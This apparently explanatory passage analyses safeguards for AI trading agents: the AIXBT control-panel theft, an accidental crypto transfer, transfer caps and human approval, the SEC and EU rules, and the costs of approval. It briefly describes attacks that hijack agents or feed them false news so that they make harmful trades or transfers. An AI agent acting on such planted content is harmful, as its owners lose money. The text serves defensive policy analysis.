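In March 2025, an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, a cryptocurrency commentary agent with its own wallet, and made it send away about $106,000 in ether. In another well-known case, an agent sent about $442,000 in cryptocurrency by mistake.

In the AIXBT attack, the intruder could give the agent instructions through its control panel, so better protection of that panel would have helped. A model that was better at spotting false reports would not necessarily have helped, because the attack did not use fake news. In the accidental case nobody had to break in, so stronger passwords and news filters would have made no difference.

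Software outside the model could have limited both losses by capping transfers or requiring a person to approve large ones, whatever the cause of the transfer. The security tax would be the delay to large payments that the owner wanted, which is small if such payments are rare. Wang and Saxena make a similar comparison between the card industry and blockchains, where transfers are final. Card payments pass through transaction limits and fraud checks whoever sends them, so these controls still apply when someone has persuaded an agent to make a bad payment.

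Neither loss came from a bad trade, so they provide little evidence about agents that trade through a stockbroker. The tools Robinhood lists let an agent look up prices and accounts and place or cancel orders, but none of them can send money to someone else. An attacker would have to profit indirectly, by making the agent trade at a bad price or by betting on the price movement that its trades caused.

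Case reports also can't show how often attacks fail, because a failed attempt usually leaves nothing to report. Ten reported thefts from agents, for example, could be the result of 20 attempts or 20,000, which would put the success rate at one in two or one in 2,000. Laboratory attack rates can't fill this gap, because they measure what happens once an agent has read the planted text, not how often attackers get an agent to read it.

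Successful attacks can also go unreported. Anyone can see a large transfer on a public blockchain, but brokerage accounts are private, and a trade based on fake news may look like bad luck. The best-known cases might involve cryptocurrency because agents there are more exposed, or only because their losses are easier to see. A lack of reported attacks on brokerage customers would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

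### Who existing rules bind

The law already requires some of the controls that the research prototypes lack, but it places the duty on brokers and trading firms. Wang and Saxena cite the two rules described earlier:

| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 (United States) | Brokers with access to the market, including for their customers' orders | Credit and capital limits on orders |
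| RTS 6 (European Union) | Investment firms that use algorithms to trade | Pre-trade checks and a way to cancel waiting orders |

A private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account is not a broker or an investment firm, and supplying the language model does not by itself make a company one. The American checks still apply when a broker covered by the rule sends the agent's order to an exchange. The broker must check the order even if it has told customers that it doesn't supervise their agents.

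Wang and Saxena argue that the 15 designs fall below the standard already set for ordinary trading algorithms. A firm that wants to deploy one of these designs can use the comparison to see what it would have to add. The comparison is less fair as a criticism of the prototypes, because they send no orders for the rules to regulate.

Even full compliance might not stop a panic, because the European requirement to cancel orders helps only with orders that are still waiting, not with sales that have already gone through.

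In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena note that regulators already treat moving prices through false social media posts as market manipulation. The threat of punishment may deter some attackers, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting on a false post, and it doesn't automatically return the money the agent's owner loses.

### Warnings in 2026

Supervisors and legislators have started to ask about agents specifically. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They asked about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by agents at registered brokers.

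These are the right concerns if the simulated crashes are a good guide. A broker's credit check looks at one customer at a time, so it wouldn't detect many agents making the same trade. To detect that, the broker or the SEC would have to compare orders across accounts, and across brokers if the agents used more than one.

However, warnings and questions about such a crash are not evidence that it is likely, and they don't require anyone to install a safeguard. They also don't settle who should pay for one. If every broker had to freeze agents' orders after a sharp fall in prices, customers would bear the cost of unnecessary halts.

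A survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and information, found that 72% of US banks lack either a way to shut off their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures. The figure combines these two gaps and covers banks' AI models in general, so it can't be used to estimate how many trading agents lack an emergency stop.

### What safeguards cost customers

There seem to be no published field measurements of how much any of these safeguards burdens users. Robinhood's figures on accounts and assets show that customers accept the product with its current controls, but not how many trades those controls delay or prevent, or how many customers turn approvals off.

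A rough calculation shows when requiring a customer's approval saves money. In Wang's backtests, described earlier, the prices of large stocks moved by an average of 0.40% within about an hour of company news. If a customer takes an hour to approve a purchase that uses their whole $1,700 account, the delay costs at most about $7 on average. Suppose also that acting on a fake report would lose 5% of the account, or $85, and that the customer always catches the fake. Approvals then save more than they cost if more than about 7% of such reports are fake.

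That leaves out the customer's time, which may be the largest burden for a small account. Few people would spend ten minutes checking each trade to save a few dollars, and those who approve trades without checking them still face the delay but get little protection. For an account of $170,000, the same ten minutes could be well worthwhile. The security tax of an approval rule may therefore depend more on the size of the account than on the quality of the agent.

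Brokers could replace this guesswork with data they probably already have. If a broker recorded the price when an agent proposed a trade and again when the customer approved it, the difference would show what the delay cost. Following the price after each rejected trade would show whether customers were blocking mistakes or good decisions. Neither measurement would require turning off approvals for any customer. Measuring how much the approvals reduce losses from attacks would be harder, because the broker would also need to find out which proposed trades were based on false news.
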